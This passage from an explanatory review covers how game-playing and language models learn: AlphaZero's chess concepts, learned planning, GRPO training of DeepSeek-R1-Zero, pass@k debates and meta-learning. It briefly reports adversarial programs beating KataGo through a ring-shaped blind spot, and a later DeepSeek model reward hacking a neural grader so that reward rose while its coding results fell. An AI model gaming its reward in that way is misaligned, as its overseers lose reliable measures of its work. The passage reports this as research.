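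Silver and colleagues take this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". The percentages are weak evidence for that on their own. A stronger player will choose a different move whenever a professional makes a mistake, even if both understand the game in the same way. The two networks' percentages also differed by only about five points, and the network trained only by self-play chose the professional's move in nearly half of all positions.

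The order in which AlphaGo Zero learned Go is clearer evidence that it differed from human players. A *ladder*, a run of forced moves in which one player chases a group of stones across the board, is one of the first things human beginners learn. AlphaGo Zero mastered it only late in training, after learning much that people consider more advanced. It also discovered many of the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners, used some of them for a while, and then came to prefer previously unknown variations.

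### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's moves alone don't show whether it represents a chess position in terms a person would recognise. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked inside its network for ideas that human players use. Some were simple, such as whether the king is in check or whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. Others came from Stockfish's formulas for scoring king safety, threats and *mobility* (how freely the pieces can move).

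For each idea they fitted a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the network's internal values that predicts whether, or how strongly, the idea applies to a position. They fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. They did this for every layer and at many stages of training. Probes generally did badly on the untrained network and on the raw description of the board, so their later success reflected something the network had learned in training. For many of the ideas, accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly.

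The researchers also estimated how much each piece contributed to the network's evaluation of a position. After about 128,000 training steps, the relative values of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens were close to those in chess manuals. The count of pieces mattered first, and mobility and king safety became important later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, reached a similar view before seeing the other results. He compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training and judged that the version at 16,000 steps valued pieces only crudely. The version at 32,000 steps beat it in all 100 games. He thought later versions improved most in evaluating attacks on the king.

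AlphaZero's choice of first moves narrowed as it trained, whereas human players' choices widened over time. White has 20 possible first moves, and the untrained network gave them almost equal probability. By the end of training, its preferences were about as varied as an even choice among seven moves. Recorded human games from before 1800 overwhelmingly begin by moving the king's pawn two squares forward, and variety increased only over the following centuries. McGrath and colleagues caution that the human records come from players who were fairly expert as a group, whereas AlphaZero's include its first games as a complete beginner.

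Separate training runs of AlphaZero also led to different opening choices. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies about equally good. In two of four runs, the network gave one of these replies a probability of around 90%, and in the other two it gave the other reply a similar probability. The designers changed only the random starting point between runs. Someone who had studied one of these networks closely could therefore have predicted the wrong reply for another.

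The match with human concepts is incomplete. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its internal values predicted Stockfish's score for threats better at first and then worse, so the human formula resembled the network partway through training more than the final network. McGrath and colleagues also searched for recurring patterns of activity without deciding in advance what to look for, and most of those they found in the later layers remain unexplained. The probes do not show whether the network uses the information they detect. The networks that learned to add, for example, contained extra circles that they did not use.

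### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If AlphaZero has useful chess concepts that people lack, strong players might be able to learn them. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

To find candidate concepts, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred in a position with lines it had considered and rejected. Each candidate was a direction in the network's internal representation, built from as few components as possible, along which the preferred line scored at least as high as the rejected ones at every step.

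The researchers then filtered the candidate concepts in two stages. First, they tested whether each concept could be taught to another machine. They took an early, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the stronger version in positions typical of the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it improved on the rest. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Second, they kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games than from its activity on human games, which removed 27.1% of those that remained.

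One of the surviving concepts involves an odd manoeuvre with a bishop. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to that central square. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade that beginners learn to avoid. With the pawn on its new square, Black's king is exposed and White stands better, whereas White would be losing if the pawn had stayed where it was.

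Each grandmaster first attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The grandmasters received no names or descriptions for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
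| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, did equally well on three and did worse on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The sample was only four grandmasters, and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have learned a more general lesson, which is to look for strange moves. They all studied AlphaZero's solutions for the same concepts they were later tested on. Without a comparison group that studied other AlphaZero positions, the study can't show how much of the gain came from those particular concepts.

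*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, concluded that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The experiment supports this only for the few concepts that passed the filters, one of which selected concepts that were easy to teach to a machine. It doesn't show how much of the discarded material a person could learn. Even for the concepts that passed, the researchers found it hard to put into words what the example positions had in common. The grandmasters could apply some of these ideas without anyone having stated them, which is common in human chess teaching but makes it hard to write an account of how the system plays.

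### Planning without a written search

In AlphaZero the designers wrote the part that looks ahead. Several studies have asked whether a network can learn to look ahead by itself.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small warehouse. The player cannot pull a box, so a careless push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent learned the game by reinforcement learning and was *model-free*, which means that its designers gave it neither a model of how the warehouse works nor a procedure for searching through moves.

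The researchers used probes to find information about future actions in the agent's internal activity and to trace how these plans formed. When they altered the plans inside the network, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly, so the agent does use them. The plans appeared in training at the same time as another sign of planning, which was that the agent did better with extra computing time. Its method closely resembled a *bidirectional search*, which works forwards from the current situation and backwards from the goal until the two meet, with many parts of the plan developing in parallel. Programmers have long written such searches by hand, so the network, without being given a method, learned one that people already knew.

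The evidence in chess comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Jenner and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), studied its network without the search. They chose tactical puzzles that have a single best line and are hard to solve without considering later moves. They then replaced the network's activity at one square with activity from a different position, and measured how much its choice of move changed. The effect was unusually large at squares where pieces would land later in the best line. Blocking a single connection that carried information between such squares sharply reduced the network's odds for the right move.

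Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play at a time, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives, as a search does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers several possible sequences of moves and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks depends strongly on the position. Neither study fully describes the algorithm. Jenner and colleagues also note that chess may favour looking ahead more than most tasks do, so the finding may not carry over to them.

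A network that can look ahead doesn't always act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner's tests on puzzles in which Leela's network fails to settle on the right move, to find out whether the look-ahead itself had broken down. As its subtitle, "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead", indicates, the network's learned bias toward moves that are usually good can outweigh a correct calculation. A researcher who had found the planning mechanism and assumed that it controlled every move would have predicted the wrong moves in these puzzles.

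### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

Self-play trains a system on the positions that arise when it plays against itself. KataGo, an open-source Go program that also learned mainly in this way, plays far better than any person, but its training left it with a weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) describes a second program, an *adversary*, trained solely to beat KataGo. The adversary plays Go badly by ordinary standards. It wins by leading KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then slowly surrounding it. KataGo fails to defend the group until it is too late, and loses all of it at once.

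Extra search did not remove the problem. The adversary could beat KataGo even when KataGo used ten million visits per move, thousands of times as many as AlphaGo Zero used in training. Silver and colleagues had argued that AlphaZero's search averages over many positions, which lets the network's errors cancel out. That works if some of the network's estimates are too high and others too low. But if the network overrates the safety of ring-shaped groups in every position the search examines, the average will contain the same mistake.

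The attack also works without a computer's precision. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry it out unaided and won convincingly against several superhuman programs, so a quirk of KataGo alone is unlikely to explain the weakness. These programs had played millions of games without learning a fact about captures that a person can learn to exploit, presumably because strong programs seldom build such rings when they play each other.

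KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested how well this worked. After further training, an adversary using rings still won 65% of games against the December 2023 version, which used 4,096 visits per move. A different adversary won by getting KataGo to give away two stones. In February 2024 the developers added positions from both of these attacks. The researchers then trained another adversary, which aimed for larger and more oblong rings, and it won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits per move. The win rate was lower than against the original KataGo, so the extra training had made the weakness harder to exploit, but a new adversary could still find ring shapes that the training had not covered.

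## Reasoning learned from rewards for correct answers

AlphaGo Zero could learn from results alone because the rules of Go determine who has won. A program can likewise check the answers to many questions in mathematics and programming. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks to train the language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). During this training, nobody showed the model how to work through a problem. Researchers still disagree about whether the training created the model's reasoning or brought out abilities already present in the base model, which had been trained on a great deal of human reasoning.

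### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. Developers usually train such a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning, but Guo and colleagues skipped that stage because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They also point out that the solutions people write often leave out the steps of checking and reconsidering.

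Each question came after a short template with instructions to reason first and then answer, putting the reasoning and the answer in separate pairs of tags. The template gave no advice on how to reason. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to proper use of the tags. A program graded the answers by matching them against a reference or by running code on test cases. The training questions excluded mathematical proofs because a program cannot easily check whether a proof is correct.

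Guo and colleagues did not reward individual steps or use a second neural network to grade the reasoning. A model can learn to exploit a grader's mistakes, a form of *reward hacking*, or earning reward in a way that defeats its purpose. They saw this happen when they used a neural network to grade how helpful a later model's responses were. The reward kept rising while the model's results on programming contests got worse.

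R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each question. The training method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), compares each attempt with the rest of its group by calculating an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards vary. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, then without the reward for using the tags, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The update makes every *token* (a word or word fragment) in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these advantages. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises it for drifting from an earlier copy of itself.

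A correct answer has a larger effect when it is rare. If only one attempt in 16 is right, its advantage is +3.87. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, they all get the same score, and the model learns nothing from the question. The base model therefore had to be able to solve some of the questions before training began.

An older method trains a second network to predict, partway through an attempt, how well the attempt will end. AlphaZero's value estimate did this for board positions. Guo and colleagues argue that such predictions are hard to make for long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written so far. GRPO drops the second network and instead compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. R1-Zero was trained with 10,400 updates, each based on 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

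### Longer working and second thoughts

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When it answered each question 16 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7%. Both scores are well above the average for human competitors. On another set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90% on the hardest level, while on the easier levels it soon reached 90% or more and stayed there.

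R1-Zero's written reasoning also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model increasingly checked its results and tried other approaches. Three people listed words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify". Guo and colleagues found that the model used these words five to seven times as often by the end of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. While working on one equation, the model interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over the steps.

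Guo and colleagues attribute the longer working solely to the model's own adaptation, but part of the growth depended on a limit they raised. They report that at step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length of an attempt, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and that both length and accuracy jumped at that point. The model used the extra room without being instructed to.

The training formula may also have contributed to the growth in R1-Zero's working. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard GRPO divides each attempt's influence by its length. A wrong attempt of 1,000 tokens therefore has each token pushed down twice as hard as a wrong attempt of 2,000 tokens, which favours longer wrong answers. Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its working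 still became longer as its rewards rose, but it stopped growing once progress slowed, and its wrong answers were much shorter. The experiment shows that longer working is weak evidence of better reasoning, though it does not show how much of R1-Zero's growth came from this bias.

R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, sometimes within a single response. Silver and Sutton expect learned reasoning to move away from human language. The mixing is at most a small step in that direction, because R1-Zero still used ordinary words from the two languages its base model had mainly trained on.

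DeepSeek then built a more readable model, DeepSeek-R1, with several further stages of training. It added a language reward equal to the share of words in the working that were in the intended language. Guo and colleagues tested the effect of this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the mixing stayed limited, mathematics scores remained about the same, and coding scores fell slightly. At least in that model, designers could therefore make the working easier to read with little loss in performance.

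DeepSeek also made R1's reasoning sound more human. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek trained R1's first version on a few thousand of these examples. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided pronouns, whereas R1 more often writes "I". Guo and colleagues chose this style because users find it more engaging. They warn that it may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that R1's vivid reasoning mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". Because people designed R1's tone, it may not show how the model thinks.

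The first version trained on these examples scored only 59.0% on AIME, and further reinforcement learning brought the final R1 up to 79.8%. But on the 2024 Chinese national school olympiad, R1-Zero scored 88.1% and R1 scored 78.8%. DeepSeek changed many other things between the two models, so the human style alone may not explain the gap.

### What the base model could already do

The claim that R1-Zero learned without human examples of reasoning applies only to its reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model was trained on a large amount of worked reasoning in mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in its training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues write that this exposure let the base model produce plausible candidate solutions, and that reinforcement learning could then pick out and improve the good ones.

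Liu and colleagues gave R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, 500 mathematics questions with R1-Zero's template and found that its responses already included reflection fairly often. One response contained "Aha!" when it reached a useful identity, and another read "Wait, I'm overthinking" before starting again. R1-Zero's responses included reflection more often, but Liu and colleagues found that responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

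R1-Zero's designers hoped to leave room for reasoning unlike that of humans. But the behaviours they describe, such as checking a result or trying another method, are ones that people use and write about. The base model already imitated these behaviours, and training made them more frequent.

A poor starting score can also exaggerate what reinforcement learning has added. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on five sets of problems. It averaged 7.9% with R1-Zero's prompt template and 33.1% with no template. After reinforcement learning, it could reach about 40% either way. Most of the gain from 7.9% therefore came from recovering an ability that the unfamiliar format had disrupted.

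The text a model has already learned from limits how much such training can improve it. Reinforcement learning barely improved Llama-3.2-3B, a small general-purpose model from Meta, until Liu and colleagues first trained it on more mathematical text. In another experiment, training the Qwen model on grade-school questions nearly doubled its accuracy on much harder ones. Those questions could hardly have taught it the harder mathematics, so the training probably strengthened habits that helped it use mathematics it had already learned.

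### Counting attempts with pass@k

To test whether a model could already solve a problem, researchers can let it try many times. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right, averaged over all the problems in a test. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are right, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no right answer. For example, if one of four attempts is right, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50% and pass@1 is 25%.

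Suppose a base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this single-attempt success rate, called pass@1, to 80%. The base model already had a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. In this case, training has made the model reliably produce a solution it could already find, rather than discover a new one.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that current reinforcement learning mainly makes it more efficient to sample reasoning that the base model could already produce. They found that the training often helps when a model has only a few attempts, but that base models catch up when they have many.

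Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with about 4 billion parameters, and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025:

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model, pass@k | After reinforcement learning, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
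| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

The trained model does much better than the base model when each gets one attempt at a problem, but this lead disappears when each gets 256. One reason is that the trained model's attempts are more alike. In 16 attempts at a problem, the base model began in 15.6 different ways on average and the trained model in 3.2.

*ProRL* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion to Yue's. It argues that with long enough reinforcement learning, a model can solve some problems that its base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. If so, experiments that found only selection may have stopped training too early.

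Pass@k alone cannot settle this. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, so no solution is completely absent from a base model, though it may be too rare to find in the number of attempts researchers can run. A right answer may also be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random 256 times would find the right one about 23% of the time. The base model in Zhang's experiment also gave more varied final answers than the trained one, so some of its successes at 256 attempts may have been guesses. To know what training has added, researchers need to examine the reasoning steps as well as the answers.

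### A puzzle in which every step can be checked

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a puzzle for this purpose in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. It uses 20 letters, each of which can expand into one to three fixed strings. In their example, *a* expands into *qs*, *q* can become *nd*, and *s* can become *iq*. No string belongs to more than one letter, so each can also contract back into exactly one letter. The puzzle is to reduce a long string to the single letter it came from. To reduce *ndiq*, a solver can write

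ndiq → qiq → qs → a

by contracting *nd* to *q*, then *iq* to *s*, then *qs* to *a*.

They first trained a small transformer from scratch on random chains of these single expansions and contractions. Because they generated all the training data, they knew it contained no shortcuts. They then trained the model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, giving it a reward of 1 if its chain was in the right format and ended on the right letter, even if a step was invalid.

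The model could write only 256 tokens. A solution written one step at a time fits within that limit at the first level of difficulty, is one step too long at the second, two steps too long at the third, and so on up to the fifth. Reinforcement learning used only problems from the first three levels.

With 1,024 attempts at each of 80 new problems, the base model solved 14, or 17.5%. It solved ten of the 16 problems at the easiest level, three at the second, one at the third and none of the 32 at the two hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at those two levels with only 16 attempts each.

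It did this by compressing its steps. One kind of shortcut, a *macro*, does several successive contractions at once. In the example above, a macro goes from *qiq* straight to *a*. A *parallel* step does independent contractions together, such as going from *ndiq* straight to *qs*. Early in training, successful chains consisted mainly of single contractions. Macros began to spread after about 5,000 training steps and overtook single contractions at around 12,500, while parallel steps became common later still. By the end, most of the macros the model used had appeared earlier in training.

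The shortcuts depended on how the base model had learned the single steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how strongly the original training data favoured contractions. When it favoured them only weakly, the model never reliably learned macros or parallel steps. They then added more contractions to the data but scattered them, so that fewer followed one another. The model trained on this data did little better, even though another data set with the same number of contractions had led to more shortcuts. The base model needed practice at sustained reductions, which reinforcement learning then compressed.

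This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can assemble a strategy that the base model almost never uses, but weaker evidence that the model learned to solve new kinds of problem. The rules are the same at every level, and the hard problems are hard only because the step-by-step solution doesn't fit in 256 tokens. With a higher token limit, the base model might have solved some of them step by step. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare the shortcuts to *chunks*, the familiar groups of pieces that expert chess players recognise.

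### Why comparing attempts can work better than copying successes

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained the model by *rejection fine-tuning*, in which it makes several attempts and learns to imitate only the right ones. This helped more than GRPO at first but soon levelled off. Both methods led the model to try many shortcuts. Most were invalid under rejection fine-tuning, whereas under GRPO invalid steps stayed rare and valid shortcuts became more common.

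The advantage formula helps explain the difference. Suppose n of G attempts at a problem succeed. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean reward is n/G and the standard deviation is √(n(G−n))/G. The formula then gives

advantage of a success = √((G−n)/n)

advantage of a failure = −√(n/(G−n))

Suppose a certain step occurs in s of the successes and f of the failures. Adding up the advantages of all the attempts that contain it gives the total push on that step:

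total push = √(n(G−n)) × (s/n − f/(G−n))

The square root is positive, so the sign depends only on the bracket. GRPO therefore encourages steps that are more common among successes than among failures and discourages those that are more common among failures.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts in a group succeed. An invalid step occurs in 2 of the 4 successes, where the model happened to choose the right letter anyway, and in 8 of the 12 failures. The difference between these rates is 2/4 − 8/12, or about −0.17. The two successes push the step up by 2 × 1.732 ≈ 3.46, and the eight failures push it down by 8 × 0.577 ≈ 4.62, so GRPO makes the step less likely. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the four successes, so it trains the model to reproduce the invalid step in two of them, and the eight failures that contain the same step have no effect.

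Copying the successes should also gradually make the step rarer, because in this example it occurs in 10 of the 16 attempts but in only half of the successes. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that with unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods push the model in the same direction, though their derivation leaves out GRPO's limits on each update. GRPO's advantage arises when a model learns repeatedly from small groups, such as the groups of four in their experiment, where a lucky success can carry a bad step into the next round.

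Comparing attempts does not check whether a step is valid. If an invalid step made success more likely, the same formula would reinforce it. The method works here because invalid steps usually lead to the wrong letter.

### The same training on a language model

Because the letter strings came from a fixed set, the model might have simply memorised the ones that earned rewards. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a puzzle about logical circuits, using Qwen3-4B, a language model already trained on ordinary text. A circuit combines true or false inputs through *gates*. An XOR gate gives true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. B XOR B is therefore always false, so A XOR (B XOR B) has the same value as A. A model can remove the two XOR gates one at a time or take a shortcut and remove both at once.

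Qwen3-4B's training data may have included such simplifications, so the researchers replaced the gates' names with meaningless symbols. They then taught the model what the symbols meant and how to remove one gate at a time, without showing it any of the shortcuts they planned to study. This fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within a limit of 128 tokens, but it rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with only 16 attempts at each. Each solution used at least one valid shortcut and no invalid steps.

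The model could also apply what it had learned to new circuits, but only to shortcuts it had practised and their close relatives. Two shortcuts that its training had required worked in all 42 new circuits where they applied, even though the variable names differed. The model also correctly replaced X OR (Y XOR Y) with X in 7 of 9 cases. Its training had never required this related shortcut, so it had learned something more general than a list of strings. It had 11 opportunities to use a different kind of simplification, which replaces (X AND Y) OR X with X, but never did.

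This second experiment provides less evidence about what was in the original Qwen3-4B, because the comparison is with a version that had just been trained to remove gates one at a time, and that training may have made shortcuts rarer. The unmodified model did not get 1,024 attempts at the same circuits.

### Borrowing a few choices from the trained model

Zhang and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting with the base model and adding as little as possible from the trained model to measure how much of the improvement returned. Both models rank the possible next tokens for the same unfinished response. If their top-ranked tokens match, the base model generates the next token as usual. If they differ, the trained model's top-ranked token is added to the response, and both models continue from there.

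The base model wrote about 96% of the tokens and borrowed the other 4%. Its accuracy rose from 10.00% to 18.44%, compared with 19.32% for the trained model. Borrowing recovered 90.5% of the gain (uncertainty range 77.0% to 108.6%). On an easier set of problems, it recovered between 86.5% and 106.6% of the gain for three pairs of models, including one from outside the Qwen family.

A borrowed token can change the rest of a response. In one case, the base model had added 404 and 405 to get 809. The trained model then supplied "Wait", and the response continued with a check for double counting. The trained model's responses averaged 6,504 tokens and the base model's 3,248. With borrowing, the base model's responses averaged 6,217 tokens, four per cent of which is about 250.

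The first word alone accounted for 35% of the total gain in accuracy. The trained model usually opened with "Alright". When Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with that word and then write the rest without intervention, its accuracy rose to 13.23%. The later choices added another 5.2 percentage points.

Those later choices are hard to sum up in a rule. In successful responses to problems that the base model had always failed, about three quarters of the changes were to ordinary words, and only about 2% were to pauses and openings such as "Wait" and "Alright". The trained model wrote "Wait" nearly six times per response, but adding the word to the base model's responses without the trained model's judgement about when to use it did harm. Forcing it in at places where the trained model often used it cut accuracy to 4.48%, and adding it after an "Alright" opening cut accuracy to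 0.26%.

It is easier to predict where the trained model will differ from the base model than which token it will choose. Using only measures such as the base model's confidence in its next token, Zhang and colleagues could locate most of the places where the two models' probabilities diverged strongly. But choosing the base model's most probable token where the models disagreed gave an accuracy of only 14.74%, so most of the benefit came from knowing which token to use.

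Borrowing also preserved more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. A model that has become less varied can therefore appear to have learned nothing new when it is given many attempts, even though its choices contain useful information. This weakens the argument from pass@k, but Zhang and colleagues say it does not prove that the trained model can reach solutions the base model cannot.

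### How far the two findings conflict

The 4% result seems to support selection and the base model's failures at 1,024 attempts seem to support creation, but both results can hold because the studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues counted the choices that training changed, while Abdulsalam and colleagues measured how often the base model could put a whole solution together. A few changed choices can make a very rare solution common. Suppose a solution depends on 20 decisions and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It will get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. If training corrected only those 20 decisions, the model would seem to have changed very little, yet the base model would almost certainly fail to find the solution in 1,024 attempts.

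The findings conflict over whether a base model catches up with its reward-trained version when given enough attempts. Zhang's base model caught up by 256 attempts, but Abdulsalam's had not by 1,024. Differences in experimental design probably explain much of this. Zhang's model, Qwen3-4B-Base, had been trained on a great deal of mathematics, and its limit of 8,192 tokens left room for several routes to an answer. Abdulsalam's letter-puzzle model had not been trained on any shortcuts and had too little room to solve the puzzles without one. *ProRL* suggests that the length of training may also matter.

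According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, the base model supplies the individual steps and reinforcement learning builds a procedure from them. This fits Zhang's result, in which the base model could write nearly all of a good solution if the trained model made a small share of the choices. In both experiments, training can fairly be described as selecting the individual steps. It is reasonable to say that training created the complete strategy in the letter puzzle, where the researchers knew everything the base model had seen, but the AIME results can be explained without that claim. Both experiments used models much smaller than R1-Zero, whose training data is too large and contains too much worked reasoning for the same kind of check.

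## Learning rules that are themselves learned

The networks described so far all learned by rules that people wrote, such as gradient descent and GRPO. In meta-learning, an outer loop adjusts the rule that an inner loop learns by.

A single number is enough to show both loops. Suppose a value v starts at 0, its target is 4, and the loss is half the squared error:

loss = (v − 4)² / 2

The loss starts at 8, with a slope of −4. One inner-loop step of gradient descent, with a step size of 0.1, moves v to 0.4 and lowers the loss to 3.6²/2 = 6.48.

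The outer loop adjusts the step size, α. One inner step moves v from 0 to 4α, so

loss after one step = (4α − 4)² / 2 = 8(1 − α)²

slope with respect to α = −16(1 − α)

At α = 0.1 this slope is negative (−14.4), so a larger step size would leave a smaller loss. With a step size of 0.01, the outer loop raises α to 0.244. When the inner loop restarts from 0, its first step now leaves a loss of 4.57.

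With enough repetitions α approaches 1, and v then reaches 4 in a single step. But a learned rule that is ideal for its training tasks can be useless on another. If a new task has a loss three times as steep, a step size of 1 moves v from 0 to 12, twice as far from the target as it started, and every further step doubles the error again.

### Networks that learn while their weights stay fixed

A *two-armed bandit* is a gambling machine with two levers that pay out at different, unknown rates. A player with 100 pulls has to spend some of them finding out which lever is better and the rest using it. A programmer could write a rule for this, such as counting each lever's wins and favouring the one with more.

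In 2016, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (*Learning to reinforcement learn*) and Duan and colleagues each had a neural network develop the procedure instead. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains how the method works on bandits. The network is *recurrent*, meaning it carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. After every pull, it receives its last action and the resulting reward, updates the hidden state and chooses again. The outer loop uses ordinary reinforcement learning to adjust the network's weights over many different bandits, to increase the total reward from all the pulls.

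The designers then freeze the weights. On a new machine, a run of losses on the left lever changes the hidden state, and the network switches to the right lever. It has learned about this machine without changing its weights. Duan and colleagues called the approach RL², because one reinforcement learning algorithm produces another. If the outer loop finds the best possible weights, the network behaves like an ideal player who knows how payout rates vary across machines and updates that knowledge after each pull.

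Meta-training doesn't always produce a system that learns. *Learning Not to Learn* (2020) used a bandit in which one lever's payout was certain and the other's was not. Under some conditions the trained networks explored, and their hidden state settled into one of two patterns depending on which lever was better. Under others they chose the certain lever every time. Both behaviours were close to the best available, because exploring uses up pulls and sometimes can't gain enough reward to make up for them. A designer who expects an adaptive system may therefore get a fixed habit that earned just as much reward in training.

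A network can also learn to handle a family of tasks without learning the rule behind it. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a 7-by-7 grid of covered tiles. The player had to uncover all the red tiles and as few blue ones as possible. In each of eight families of boards, the red tiles followed a rule, such as forming a rectangle or a symmetrical pattern.

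For each family, Kumar and colleagues made matching boards without the rule. They trained a separate neural network to guess a hidden tile from the rest of the board, then redrew random boards tile by tile from its guesses. These boards had nearly the same statistics as the originals, such as how often neighbouring tiles shared a colour. People did better on the rule-based boards than on the matching ones, while the meta-trained networks did slightly better on the matching ones. People beat the networks on the rule-based boards in seven of the eight families, even though the networks had trained on each family and people had received only brief instructions.

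The matching boards may have favoured the networks because a neural network generated them. Even so, the experiment shows why good scores on new boards are weak evidence that the outer loop has produced the intended rule.

### Learning from examples in a prompt

Language models also learn while their weights stay fixed. If a prompt contains "1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 →", a model will probably continue with 6. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Training to predict ordinary text serves as the outer loop, because many documents contain lists, tables and exercises whose earlier lines help predict later ones. Unlike the bandit networks, whose designers chose tasks to teach them to learn, language models acquire this ability from text that people wrote for other reasons.

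Von Oswald and colleagues, in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), proposed that the model in effect runs gradient descent in its activity. In a simple case the algebra is exact. Suppose a predictor multiplies its input x by a weight w, which starts at 0, and takes one gradient step on two examples, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), using half the squared error as the loss. The weight becomes

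w = α(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂)

and the prediction for a new input x is

wx = α[(x₁x)y₁ + (x₂x)y₂]

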